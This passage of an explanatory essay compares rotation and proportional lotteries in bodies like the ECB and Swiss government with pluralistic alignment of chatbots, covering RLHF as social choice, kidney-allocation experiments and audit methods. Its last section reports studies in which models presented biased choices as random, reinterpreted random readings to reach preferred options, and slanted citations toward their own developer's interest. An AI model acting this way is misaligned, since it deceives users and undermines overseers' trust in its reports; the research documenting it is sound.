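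Proportional turns would make rotation harder to sustain for small groups. In the model above, a party that alternates with one other will hand over office if the chance of another term is at least 62 percent. A group that holds one term in ten waits through nine others, so that chance must be about 93 percent for it to hand over. Equal turns keep everyone's wait short when there are few groups.

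The European Central Bank (ECB) is a rare case in which how often a member votes formally depends on the size of their country's economy and financial sector. The governors from the five top-ranked euro countries share four votes, and the other 16 have shared 11 since Bulgaria joined in January 2026, according to the ECB. A governor in the first group votes in 80 percent of months, and one in the second in about 69 percent. Five governors in the second group now go without a vote each month, though an ECB blog post still gives the earlier figure of four. According to the same post, the order is random within each group, and governors without a vote can still attend and speak.

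Voting frequency is far from proportional to economic size. Germany's economy is more than 150 times the size of Malta's, but Germany's governor votes only 16 percent more often. This difference will grow if another country joins, because the ECB's statute would then divide the 22 governors into three groups, and those from the smallest countries would vote in half of the months. The six members of the bank's executive board vote every time, which further limits what any one country gains from its turn.

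Switzerland has no formula for proportional turns but comes closer to them. The Swiss People's Party has 28 percent of the vote and two of the seven seats in government, as Blick's *Parmelin tritt zurück* notes. If councillors serve for similar periods, equal turns among the seven will give the party two presidencies in seven, or 29 percent. Vote shares and turns match less closely for other parties. The Liberals and the Centre each won about 14 percent in 2023, but the Liberals have two seats and the Centre has one.

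The Red and Blue council could copy this method by electing a committee of three Reds and two Blues and letting each member chair it for a year. Every person would have an equal turn, and Blue would chair 40 percent of the time. Ireland's parties instead varied the length of the turns. Fianna Fáil won 56 percent of the two parties' combined seats in 2024 and will hold the premiership about 57 percent of the time if the parliament lasts its full term, though the bargaining may have produced this close match by coincidence.

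None of this is strong evidence that proportional rotation would work. The experiments tested only pairs of equal players with equal turns. The institutions are well-known cases, not a random sample, and the stable ones tend to combine weak offices with strong courts, established customs or prosperity, so it is hard to tell which of these sustained the rotation. Bosnia's chair and Malaysia's monarchy suggest that a weak office helps even where politics is unsettled, but they are only two cases.

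Rotating the chair is different from rotating the power to decide. When a Swiss president takes office, her party wins no more votes in the government than it did the year before. The council's schedule would let Blue decide 20 questions that Red could otherwise win, so it is more like the Nigerian presidency or an Israeli coalition deal than the Swiss rotation. A council that adopts such a schedule should make Blue's decisions binding without a confirming vote and require Blue's consent to change the order.

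## Whether an AI system's answers are a series of collective decisions

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether their city should expand its car-free streets. Half the population wants a broad expansion, 30 percent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 percent want no change. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses these made-up figures to illustrate *distributional pluralism*, the aim that a model's answers to a question vary in the same proportions as a population's views.

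If the chatbot always gave the most popular answer, the 20 percent would be like a lasting minority under majority rule, and none of the million answers would express their view. If it instead drew each answer at random with chances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, about 200,000 answers, or 20 percent, would express it. Luck would rarely move that share by more than a tenth of a percentage point, far less than in the council's 50 draws.

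Researchers came to this comparison partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training a model on people's judgments about which of its answers are better. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when those people disagree about what a good answer is, combining their judgments amounts to making a collective choice. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compare the spread of a model's repeated answers with that of people's views. They warn that always giving the same answer to a disputed moral question can suppress minority views.

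As one remedy, Halpern and colleagues describe training several versions of a model on different outlooks and picking one at random for each answer. "Over repeated use," they write, "mixture sampling preserves population-level diversity." They think this could be especially useful in creative work, because trained models tend to repeat a few highly rated answers. That is a reason to want variety, but it does not show that any group is owed a share of the answers. Showing that would require an argument that the chatbot's answers resemble the council's decisions.

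### Whom an answer binds

When the council draws a Blue ballot, the result applies to all 100 members. A chatbot that tells one resident the city should keep its streets as they are doesn't open or close any street, and she can ignore the answer, argue with it or ask a different chatbot.

Other AI systems do make decisions that bind people. If a hospital let a model choose between two patients who needed the same kidney, the choice would bind both. A system that removes posts from a website affects everyone who wrote those posts or might have read them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the legitimate stakeholders in a decision as groups whose welfare, rights or responsibilities the decision materially affects. By that standard, the patients have a claim to be considered in the kidney decision, but a stranger who dislikes car-free streets has little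 claim on what a chatbot tells someone else about such streets.

The stranger has a better complaint about the million answers taken together. If a widely used chatbot gives everyone the same opinion, it may change how people vote. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) cites an experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on moral dilemmas shifted people's judgements more than they realised. A minority could reasonably object to a company having that much influence over public debate. But the company could meet this objection without drawing lots, by having the chatbot describe all three positions in every answer.

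### One choice copied many times

Unlike the council, which makes 50 decisions about 50 questions, the chatbot's developer makes one decision about how the chatbot should respond to questions like the one about streets, and the chatbot applies it a million times. Developers can make very different choices. In one case that Dickerson and colleagues tested, two 32-year-old patients who did not drink differed only in that one had one dependent and the other had two. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the kidney to the patient with two dependents in all 60 runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gave it to the patient with one in 92 percent of runs.

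Luck has almost no effect over a million sampled answers, so the developer can give each view very nearly the number of answers it intends. This is closer to dividing a budget than to drawing lots for a hall. But each user faces a lottery with a single draw. Suppose a woman's mother has dementia and asks every morning where her husband is, although he died five years ago. The woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her mother the truth. She might ask only once, and it does not help her that other people got different advice.

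A user who asks about many subjects gets a series of answers, but if the system draws a viewpoint at random for each one, she could get a libertarian's view on taxes and a socialist's view on rent. She might reasonably want either person's views, or both side by side, but probably not a mixture that no one believes.

### Who gains when a view gets its share

A Blue councillor gains from a Blue win because she wanted that result and it affects her. What she would gain from a chatbot giving Blue's opinion to a Red who lives somewhere else is less clear. She might hope it would persuade him, but people have a weaker claim to have their opinions heard than to share in making decisions.

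Suppose the people asking about streets hold the same mixture of views as the population. The table compares three ways of answering them.

| How the chatbot answers | Overall shares of the three views | Users who get the view they already hold |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the most popular view | 100/0/0 | 50% |
| Draws a view at random for each user | 50/30/20 | 38% |
| Gives each user her own view | 50/30/20 | 100% |

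The last two methods produce the same overall shares but very different results for individual users. Telling people what they already think is not necessarily good for them, so the last column is not a ranking of the methods. It does show that a developer could meet a proportional target without serving the groups whose shares it matches.

Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example, in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another group of the same size prefer option A. A model that swapped the two figures would badly misrepresent both groups, but half of its answers overall would still favour A, matching the two groups combined. They also note that matching a population's views does not guarantee any particular user a suitable answer.

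### What users are owed

A chatbot should answer factual questions accurately, whatever the public believes. If one person in ten thinks antibiotics cure colds, a chatbot that gave each answer in proportion to how many people believe it would misinform roughly 100,000 of every million people who asked.

Users can also expect a system to treat similar cases alike. If two residents ask about car-free streets and the chatbot draws lots separately for each, they will get different recommendations 62 percent of the time. That may be harmless, but separate draws would be unfair if the system were deciding whether to remove identical posts by the two residents. Dworkin objects to checkerboard laws for the same reason, and the remedy is again to draw lots for a general rule rather than for each case.

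Models already answer inconsistently without deliberate sampling. Nokhiz and colleagues tested three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on four moral dilemmas, including the one about the mother with dementia. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts that appealed to duties, three to consequences and three to character. The three models gave 108 answers to the 36 prompts. They then used Gemini-based software and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements and looked for conflicts between answers to prompts of the same type.

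The dementia dilemma produced the most conflict. With prompts about duties, seven of its nine pairs of answers (78 percent) conflicted, compared with 25 percent across all four dilemmas. For prompts about consequences, the paper reports an average of 22 percent, although its entries average 19 percent.

The 78 percent figure probably overstates how often the models gave contradictory advice. The paper's worked example pairs a prompt about whether it was right to lie to the mother with one about whether it was right to tell her the truth. Both of Llama's answers included the point that lying could be compassionate. Nokhiz and colleagues counted the pair as a conflict because one answer based the morality of the choice on motives and consequences, and the other on a duty to weigh honesty against harm. A daughter could still make the same choice after reading either answer.

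In a simpler test from the kidney experiments, Dickerson and colleagues described the two patients in the opposite order. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its usual choice in about five of 14 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in none, and most of the other seven models in one or two.

This kind of inconsistency is not a fair lottery, because the chances do not depend on how many people support each option and whoever writes the prompt can influence the result. It would also make a deliberate lottery harder to audit. If two similar patients got different results, an inspector would need many repeated runs to tell whether the difference came from a fair draw or from the order of the descriptions.

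### Settling kidney cases by chance

Dickerson and colleagues used 14 cases from an earlier study of human participants. Each case described two patients by age, daily drinks before diagnosis and number of dependents, and the task was to choose which of them should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in one respect in nine cases and in more than one in the other five. The researchers ran each model through all 14 cases 60 times.

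On average, 17.3 percent of people chose the patient whom most people had rejected. For comparison, the researchers report how often each of eight models departed from its own most common choice. This ranged from 0.2 percent of runs for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

These figures compare many people with repeated runs of one model. Any one of those people might also have given the same answers 60 times in a row. Dickerson and colleagues acknowledge this criticism but reply that a hospital or company would consult one system repeatedly, so the spread of that system's answers is what matters in practice.

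They then repeated the experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it at fairly similar rates across the cases, while models chose it significantly less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often among the models, but still well below the human rate. The researchers also replaced the coin with four other ways of not choosing:

- both patients deserve the kidney
- neither patient deserves it
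- the patients are too similar
- more information is needed

The models rarely chose any of these either. When the researchers presented each case without the earlier ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the coin every time in two cases where the patients differed only in how much they drank. When the researchers raised the setting that controls how random a model's output is, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose the coin almost every time, but much of their output became gibberish. Dickerson and colleagues also cite studies in which models failed to randomise their moves in rock-paper-scissors. A group that wants a fair draw should therefore use a random-number generator rather than a chatbot.

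The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The cases also leave out medical compatibility and the other rules that govern real transplants.

Even if current models behave the same way, that doesn't mean they should answer in proportion to public opinion. Suppose 83 percent of the public would give a kidney to one patient and 17 percent to the other. Sampling in proportion would give the second patient a 17 percent chance because of public disapproval of her drinking. A coin toss would give her a 50 percent chance because it treats the two patients' claims as equal. People who choose the coin want patients to have equal chances, as Taurek argued, rather than opinions to have equal or proportional shares.

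Decisiveness is also partly desirable when a system allocates kidneys, because patients in the same situation should get the same result. The more serious problem is that a model may consistently apply priorities that the people affected do not share. For example, most people favoured patients with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually favoured those with fewer. Adding randomness would make the model apply this priority less consistently but would not correct it.

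### Answering without a draw

A chatbot can often present several views in one answer. This works whenever the user wants to understand a dispute and has time to read about more than one side, as in the car-free streets example. The answer can also say roughly how many people hold each view, so users learn what the public thinks without being assigned a view at random. Dickerson and colleagues recommend a similar approach to ethical decisions, in which a system shows several plausible recommendations and how common each one is. The developer still has to decide which views to include, and Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can generate many different answers without covering the positions people hold.

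A system can offer a compromise instead of sampling if most sides can accept one. Halpern and colleagues list such consensus statements among the alternatives. They play the same part as plan C did for the council, and a draw between the original positions would leave them out.

Adapting to the user makes a lottery unnecessary when the question is about her own life and she has said what matters to her. The woman with the dying mother might say that she promised never to lie to her mother, and the chatbot could help her keep that promise gently. Adapting works less well when the system has to guess. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight models 20 of a person's earlier kidney decisions and asked them to predict the next 20. With these examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, and the accuracy of most other models changed little. A simple statistical model fitted to the same 20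 decisions reached 77 percent. Halpern and colleagues add that heavy personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, so it suits personal choices better than public controversies.

A system can also decline to take sides. That is reasonable when a user asks whom to vote for, because she can decide without the chatbot's opinion. It does not work when someone has to act. If a moderation system declines to judge a post, the post still either stays up or comes down, so one side gets its way by default. In such cases, the system has to pass the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

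Bao and colleagues suggest how to choose among these responses. If facts are missing, the system should ask for them, abstain or refer the question to someone else. If people would disagree even when they had all the facts, it should keep several positions in view, adapt to a legitimate context or involve the people affected. They wrote 91 test prompts in which values conflicted, people disagreed or information was missing, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 responses handled the problem well, and 27.2 percent did so at least partly. The test was small and designed as a demonstration, but it suggests that developers cannot yet assume models will pick the right alternative on their own.

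### Which uses resemble the council

The argument from repetition fits best when a system repeatedly makes binding choices for the same people, as the council does, and it applies unchanged when software makes those choices. For example, an assistant might pick the music for a shared office every day. If the same 60 people always outvote the same 40, the assistant is in effect holding the council's lottery, and it could also keep a running account.

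| Use of AI | Whom it affects | How well the argument from repetition fits | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring choices for one group, such as office music | The same members each time | Well | Draw lots in proportion to support, or keep a running account |
| Stories, names and pictures | Mainly the user | Partly, as a reason for variety | Sample widely, with no need for exact shares |
| Imitating a population's answers to a survey | The researcher and those who rely on the results | Not needed, since varied answers are the purpose | Sample in proportion and check each subgroup |
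| Explaining a public controversy | The user, and public debate over many answers | Weakly | Present the main views and say how common they are |
| Personal advice | Mainly the user, who may ask once | Poorly | Adapt to the values she states, or set out her options |
| Moderating posts | Authors and readers | Poorly for single posts, better for choosing a general rule | Apply one rule to all similar posts |
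| Allocating kidneys | Patients, usually once | Poorly | Follow a public rule and toss a coin only between equal claims |
| Questions of fact | Anyone who relies on the answer | Not at all | Give the best-supported answer and say how certain it is |

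## Making an AI system answer in proportion to a population's views

Some AI systems should answer in proportion to people's views, such as one that imitates a survey or picks an office's music, and their builders need a way to produce the right shares. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this aim distributional pluralism. The paper also describes models that give the range of reasonable answers in one reply and models that users can steer towards a particular outlook.

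Many developers already collect people's views for RLHF. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a *reward model*, a program that gives higher scores to the answers annotators tend to pick, and then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Developers usually pool the comparisons without regard to who made them, and a minority's view can disappear at several points in this process.

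### Drawing a person for each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies the most direct method, in which the system draws one person from the population for each question a user asks and answers as that person would.

In their model, the system always chooses between two candidate answers. Each answer has features, such as how cautious or how detailed it is. Each person gives every feature a positive or negative weight, and an answer's value to her is the weighted sum of its features. A developer who estimates a person's weights from her past comparisons can predict her choice between two new answers.

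Drawing a person is strategy-proof in this model for the same reason as drawing a ballot: someone who reports false weights can only worsen the answers the system gives when it draws her. Other rules are also strategy-proof here, because Gibbard's theorem does not cover preferences this simple. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the system remains strategy-proof if it settles each question by any vote in which extra support never hurts an answer and a unanimous choice always wins. A majority vote on every question qualifies, as it does for the council's yes-or-no questions.

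Storing a separate model for every person would be cumbersome. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can match the average results of a draw among them, as long as its answers are partly random. They summarise a model by its *impact*, which is how much of each feature its choices provide on average, compared with tossing a coin between the two answers. A person's average benefit depends only on the model's impact and her own weights. The draw's impact is the average of the impacts that different people would consider ideal, and some single model can always match that average or come as close to it as the developer likes.

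A single model can match everyone's average benefit and still give the wrong shares on individual questions. Suppose answers differ only in how strongly they favour car-free streets. The two possible answers are one point apart on this scale for half of the questions and two points apart for the other half. Sixty percent of people always want the stronger answer, and the rest always want the weaker one. Drawing a person gives the stronger answer 60 percent of the time on every question. The single model gives it about 56 percent of the time when the answers are one point apart and 62 percent when they are two points apart. Everyone's average benefit is the same under both methods, but an auditor who checked the model one question at a time would find the wrong shares.

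### What the draw costs

The draw can do badly when a few people care far more than the rest. Suppose 90 people prefer answer A by one unit each, and ten prefer B by 20 units each. Giving A produces 90 units in total, and giving B produces 200. A random draw gives A nine times in ten, so it averages 101 units, less than the 145 from a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure benefit as the improvement over a coin toss, so by their measure the draw does harm here. They prove that, when more than one person's welfare counts, no random dictatorship can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible benefit. A majority vote would do even worse here, because it would always give A.

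They also calculated the loss for four sets of real choices. The table shows how much of the best possible benefit the draw gives up when everyone's welfare counts equally. The last column shows how often a person's estimated weights correctly predicted choices of hers that the researchers had held back.

| Choices about | Average split of opinion | Benefit lost by drawing a person | Correct predictions |
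|---|---|---|---|
| Who should get a kidney | 83/17 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Which model answer is better | 80/20 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Where donated food should go | 76/24 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | about 70/30 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

The second row, the most relevant to chatbots, covers 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 comparisons of model answers by people in five countries. If every comparison had split 80/20 and everyone had cared equally, the draw would have satisfied 68 percent of people on average, and always following the majority would have satisfied 80 percent. Those are gains of 18 and 30 points over a coin toss, so the draw would have lost 40 percent of majority rule's gain. The actual loss was 26 percent because opinion was more united on the comparisons where the average person had more to gain.

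Some of these annotators still did worse under the draw than they would have under a coin toss. The same was true under RLHF and under the rule that maximizes the total benefit, but when people's choices were consistent, benefits varied less between them under the draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a rule that maximizes the total while keeping everyone above a floor. It removed the worst outcomes but lowered the average benefit. Unlike the draw, it depends on how strongly people appear to feel, so an annotator could gain by exaggerating.

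These results come from calculations on recorded choices, and no chatbot was trained. They depend on the estimated weights. A system that draws an annotator can only answer as it predicts she would, and for model answers the prediction was wrong about a quarter of the time. In the trolley problems, the predictions were only slightly better than guessing, so the 41.8 percent figure is the least reliable.

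### How a 51/49 split becomes 100/0

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, examine what happens when opinion is almost evenly divided. If 51 annotators prefer answer A and 49 prefer B, the reward model scores A slightly higher, and a chatbot that learns to maximize the score gives A every time.

A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the same problem. It trains the chatbot towards a maximal lottery, which always picks the majority's answer when there are only two options. If two of A's 51 supporters changed their minds, both methods would switch from always giving A to always giving B.

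This seems to contradict another result in Wojtowicz and colleagues' paper, but both results are correct because the two papers mean different things by RLHF. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model trained by RLHF has the same average impact as a system that picks a random annotator for each question and copies her choice, provided that training and use involve the same mix of questions. In their version, training stops once the model's choice probabilities fit the annotators' choices, and users get answers drawn with those probabilities. In Kim and colleagues' version, fitting the choices only produces the scores, and further training then pushes the chatbot towards whichever answer scores highest.

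Developers often end up between these two versions, because they add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Suppose annotators favour A by 60 to 40 and the penalty has strength *t*. With a standard reward model that fits this split exactly, the fully trained chatbot's odds of giving A are

(starting odds of A) × (60/40)^(1/*t*).

If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the results are as follows.

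| Strength of the penalty (*t*) | How often the chatbot gives A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |
| Close to 0 | Nearly 100% |

The first row matches Wojtowicz and colleagues' version and the last matches Kim and colleagues'. The rows in between favour the majority, which helps explain why trained models tend to repeat a few highly rated answers. The chatbot's answers also depend on the starting model. If that model already gives A 90 percent of the time, the chatbot will give A 93 percent of the time even when *t* is 1.

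A chatbot that has learned the right shares can still answer in different proportions, because most systems have a *temperature* setting that controls how random the output is. For a choice between two one-word answers, halving the temperature squares the odds, so a model that learned 60/40 would answer 69/31. At a temperature of zero, it would always give the more likely answer.

Copying annotators' choices also gives them a reason to seem more certain than they are. Someone who only slightly prefers cautious answers might pick the cautious one in 60 percent of similar pairs. If she picked it every time, she would move the model further in her direction. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF is therefore not strategy-proof when annotators choose somewhat inconsistently, as real people do. Nobody could gain this way if every annotator were perfectly consistent, but in their kidney data,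 people contradicted themselves on 6.9 percent of repeated comparisons.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

With three or more possible answers, pooled comparisons may not reveal how many people rank each answer first. Kim and colleagues show this with two populations whose pooled comparisons are identical. In the first, a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. In the second, two-thirds rank them A, B, C and a third rank them C, B, A.

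In both populations, A beats B, A beats C, and B beats C, each by two to one, so a developer who sees only the pooled comparisons cannot tell the populations apart. But random dictatorship would give B a one-third chance in the first population and no chance in the second, so no method that uses only the pooled comparisons can reproduce random dictatorship. The developer could avoid the problem by asking people for their favourite answer, or by recording who made each comparison and estimating each person's preferences separately, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do.

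Kim and colleagues propose a substitute for developers who have only pooled comparisons. Their rule gives each answer a chance proportional to its lowest share in any head-to-head comparison. An answer's share of first choices can't be larger than this, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to each rival.

| Answer | Ranked first, population 1 | Ranked first, population 2 | Lowest head-to-head share | Chance under the substitute |
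|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| B | 33% | 0% | 33% | 25% |
| C | 33% | 33% | 33% | 25% |

Every answer gets at least three-quarters of its proportional chance, whichever population is the real one. The rule gives exact shares when there are two answers, but its guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule based on pooled comparisons can guarantee every answer more than 2/*m* of its proportional chance in all populations, where *m* is the number of answers, so the guarantee can be at most a tenth with 20 answers.

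The substitute is not strategy-proof, because a group can lower the rivals' shares in the head-to-head comparisons by falsely ranking its favourite's strongest rivals last. Kim and colleagues prove that a group with 40 percent of the population can never raise its favourite's chance above 70 percent this way. That limit is loose, but it rules out the complete takeover that a group of that size can sometimes achieve under RLHF.

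In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues train a small set of reward models instead of one. For each pair of answers, they aim for the share of models that prefer the first to match the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer the first answer, three of five equally weighted models should too. The developer can then train a version of the chatbot on each reward model and pick one version at random for each reply.

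This method keeps disagreement that a single score would hide, and the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. But it can't recover information missing from the comparisons. Three reward models with population 1's rankings would match the data perfectly, and so would three with population 2's, yet the first set would give B a third of the replies and the second would give it none.

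### How the substitute performed

Kim and colleagues tested their rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and then on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one of the three language-model tests, 1,000 simulated people had favourites among ten colours. In the other two, another language model, GPT-4.1, simulated evaluators who differed in expertise or in style.

The *win rate* in the table is the chance that an evaluator prefers the system's answer to a random film or to the original model's answer. The *lowest match* is the smallest ratio of an answer's probability to its share of first choices, so 100 percent would mean perfect proportionality. The standard method is RLHF for the films. For the rest, it is direct preference optimization, a related method that needs no separate reward model.

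| Test | Win rate, standard method | Win rate, substitute | Lowest match, standard method | Lowest match, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78% | 60% | 0% | 49% |
| Colours | 86% | 62% | 0% | 9% |
| Expertise | 77% | 76% | 13% | 14% |
| Style | 85% | 84% | 38% | 50% |

The film results are encouraging. Even the most under-represented group's favourite got about half of its proportional chance, though the average evaluator was less satisfied, as expected when a system stops following the majority. The language model did poorly in the colour test, where at least one colour typically got less than a tenth of its share. In the expertise test, the substitute barely differed from the standard method.

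Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker contrast in the last two tests partly to mistakes GPT-4.1 made in its other task, judging which group each answer suited. They describe the experiments as initial evidence. The rule needs further testing before a developer can rely on it to produce accurate shares in a chatbot.

Their rule also has a setting that shifts probability towards answers with broad support. At one extreme it produces the shares above, and at the other it always picks the answer that beats every rival head to head, if there is one. No rule can both always pick that winner and give every group's favourite a chance, so the developer has to choose a setting between the two extremes.

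### Checking the shares

The lowest match is a strict test because neglecting even one view gives a low score. The total error can be small despite such neglect. The table compares two chatbots when opinion on car-free streets again splits 50/30/20 and the 20% group wants no change.

| Chatbot | Shares of its answers | Points in the wrong place | Lowest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68/30/2 | 18 | 10% |
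| Second | 32/42/26 | 18 | 64% |

Each chatbot misallocates 18 percentage points of its answers, but the first almost never gives the view of people who want no change. An auditor who cares about persistent minorities should report both measures, overall and for each subgroup.

Halpern and colleagues test for pairwise calibration, which means that on each pair of answers, the system's preferences split in the same proportions as the annotators'. The test suits a developer who has only comparisons, but a system can pass it and still get the shares of first choices wrong, as the two populations above show.

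Each of these tests requires many answers to the same question. If a view appears in about 20 percent of answers, an auditor needs about 1,600 answers to estimate its share to within two percentage points. She should collect them with the temperature and instructions that real users will get, and with several wordings of the question.

She also has to decide which view each answer expresses. When the possible answers form a short list, such as ten colours, she can read their probabilities directly from the model. A human or another model has to sort free text, and sorting errors can look like errors in the shares. If a classifier mistakes one in ten of the majority's answers for the minority's view, a chatbot that gives the minority 10 percent of its answers will appear to give the minority as much as 19 percent.

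### Whose views, and with what weight

An AI system can match the views of its target population exactly and still represent the wrong people. For a question about a city's streets, the relevant population could be the city's residents, everyone who travels there, or the chatbot's users around the world. These groups may disagree, and no training method can determine which of them the system should represent.

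Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that RLHF already gives people weights, through the choice of who labels the data. If a developer pools all comparisons, an annotator who makes 200 of them counts ten times as much as one who makes 20. If the developer weights annotators equally instead, each country's weight still depends on how many annotators the recruiters found there.

The weights can also vary by subject. Suppose Blues make 40 percent of all comparisons but only 10 percent of those about streets. A model that copies the annotators will give the Blues' view of streets about 10 percent of the time, even though the pool as a whole looks representative. Random dictatorship requires each person's weight to be the same on every question.

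The developer also has to set the weights before seeing anyone's answers. Drawing a person is strategy-proof for any fixed weights, but if the weights depend on what people report, someone might gain by misreporting. Publishing the weights in advance would also let outsiders object before they know whom the choice favours. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that the weights give power to whoever sets them, but do not say who should set them.

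### Making the draw outside the model

A developer might try to skip this training by giving a chatbot the list of views and their shares and telling it to pick one at random. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether models can make such a choice fairly. They asked each model to rate 100 leisure activities, from hikes to hunting trips, on a scale from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they gave it two of the activities, said a group of friends couldn't agree on which to do, and asked it to pick one completely at random.

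Each model made 10,000 such choices without tools. The researchers also ran versions in which the model could check a clock accurate to a millionth of a second or toss a fair coin. They calculated the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it, which would be about zero if the picks were random.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82 without tools, 0.53 with the clock and 0.14 with the coin. The model checked the clock every time, but often decided what the reading meant only after seeing it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did the same in one example, where it had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and a night of bottle service at a club at 20.5. After one even reading, it used the rule that even numbers meant the first option, which was the climb. When that rule would have selected the club, it used a different rule and chose the climb again.

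Most of the models that Betley and colleagues tested showed some bias. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at their highest reasoning setting. The biased models usually presented their picks as random, so a user reading the replies would not have noticed the bias.

The ratings may partly reflect what a model predicts will be good for the friends. Betley and colleagues found that the models' stated preferences usually explained the picks better than such predictions did, but the two sets of scores were too similar to rule out the predictions as an explanation. The distinction hardly matters for a lottery, because the picks are not random in either case.

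The test used even odds and leisure activities, so it does not show how a model would handle a 50/30/20 split over city streets. It does show that giving a model a source of randomness is not enough if the model also gets to interpret the result. The developer should therefore make the draw in ordinary software:

1. Fix the list of views, their shares and the range of random numbers that selects each view.
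2. Generate the number before the model writes anything.
3. Tell the model only which view to express, so that it has no alternatives to choose between.
4. Keep the same draw if the user repeats the question, since otherwise she could keep asking until her favourite view came up.
5. Record the number and the reply, so that an auditor can check that they match.

An outside draw controls which view the user gets, but not how well the model presents it. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, users asked for research on whether interesting work matters more than pay or promotion. Claude Fable 5 sometimes cited a paper about reshaping one's job, which usually supports accepting a less interesting post. It cited the paper in 50 percent of replies when the new job was at Anthropic, its developer, and in 15 percent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. A model could similarly give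 a minority's view its full share of replies but argue for it badly each time. Auditors should therefore ask people who hold each view whether the replies state it as they would.
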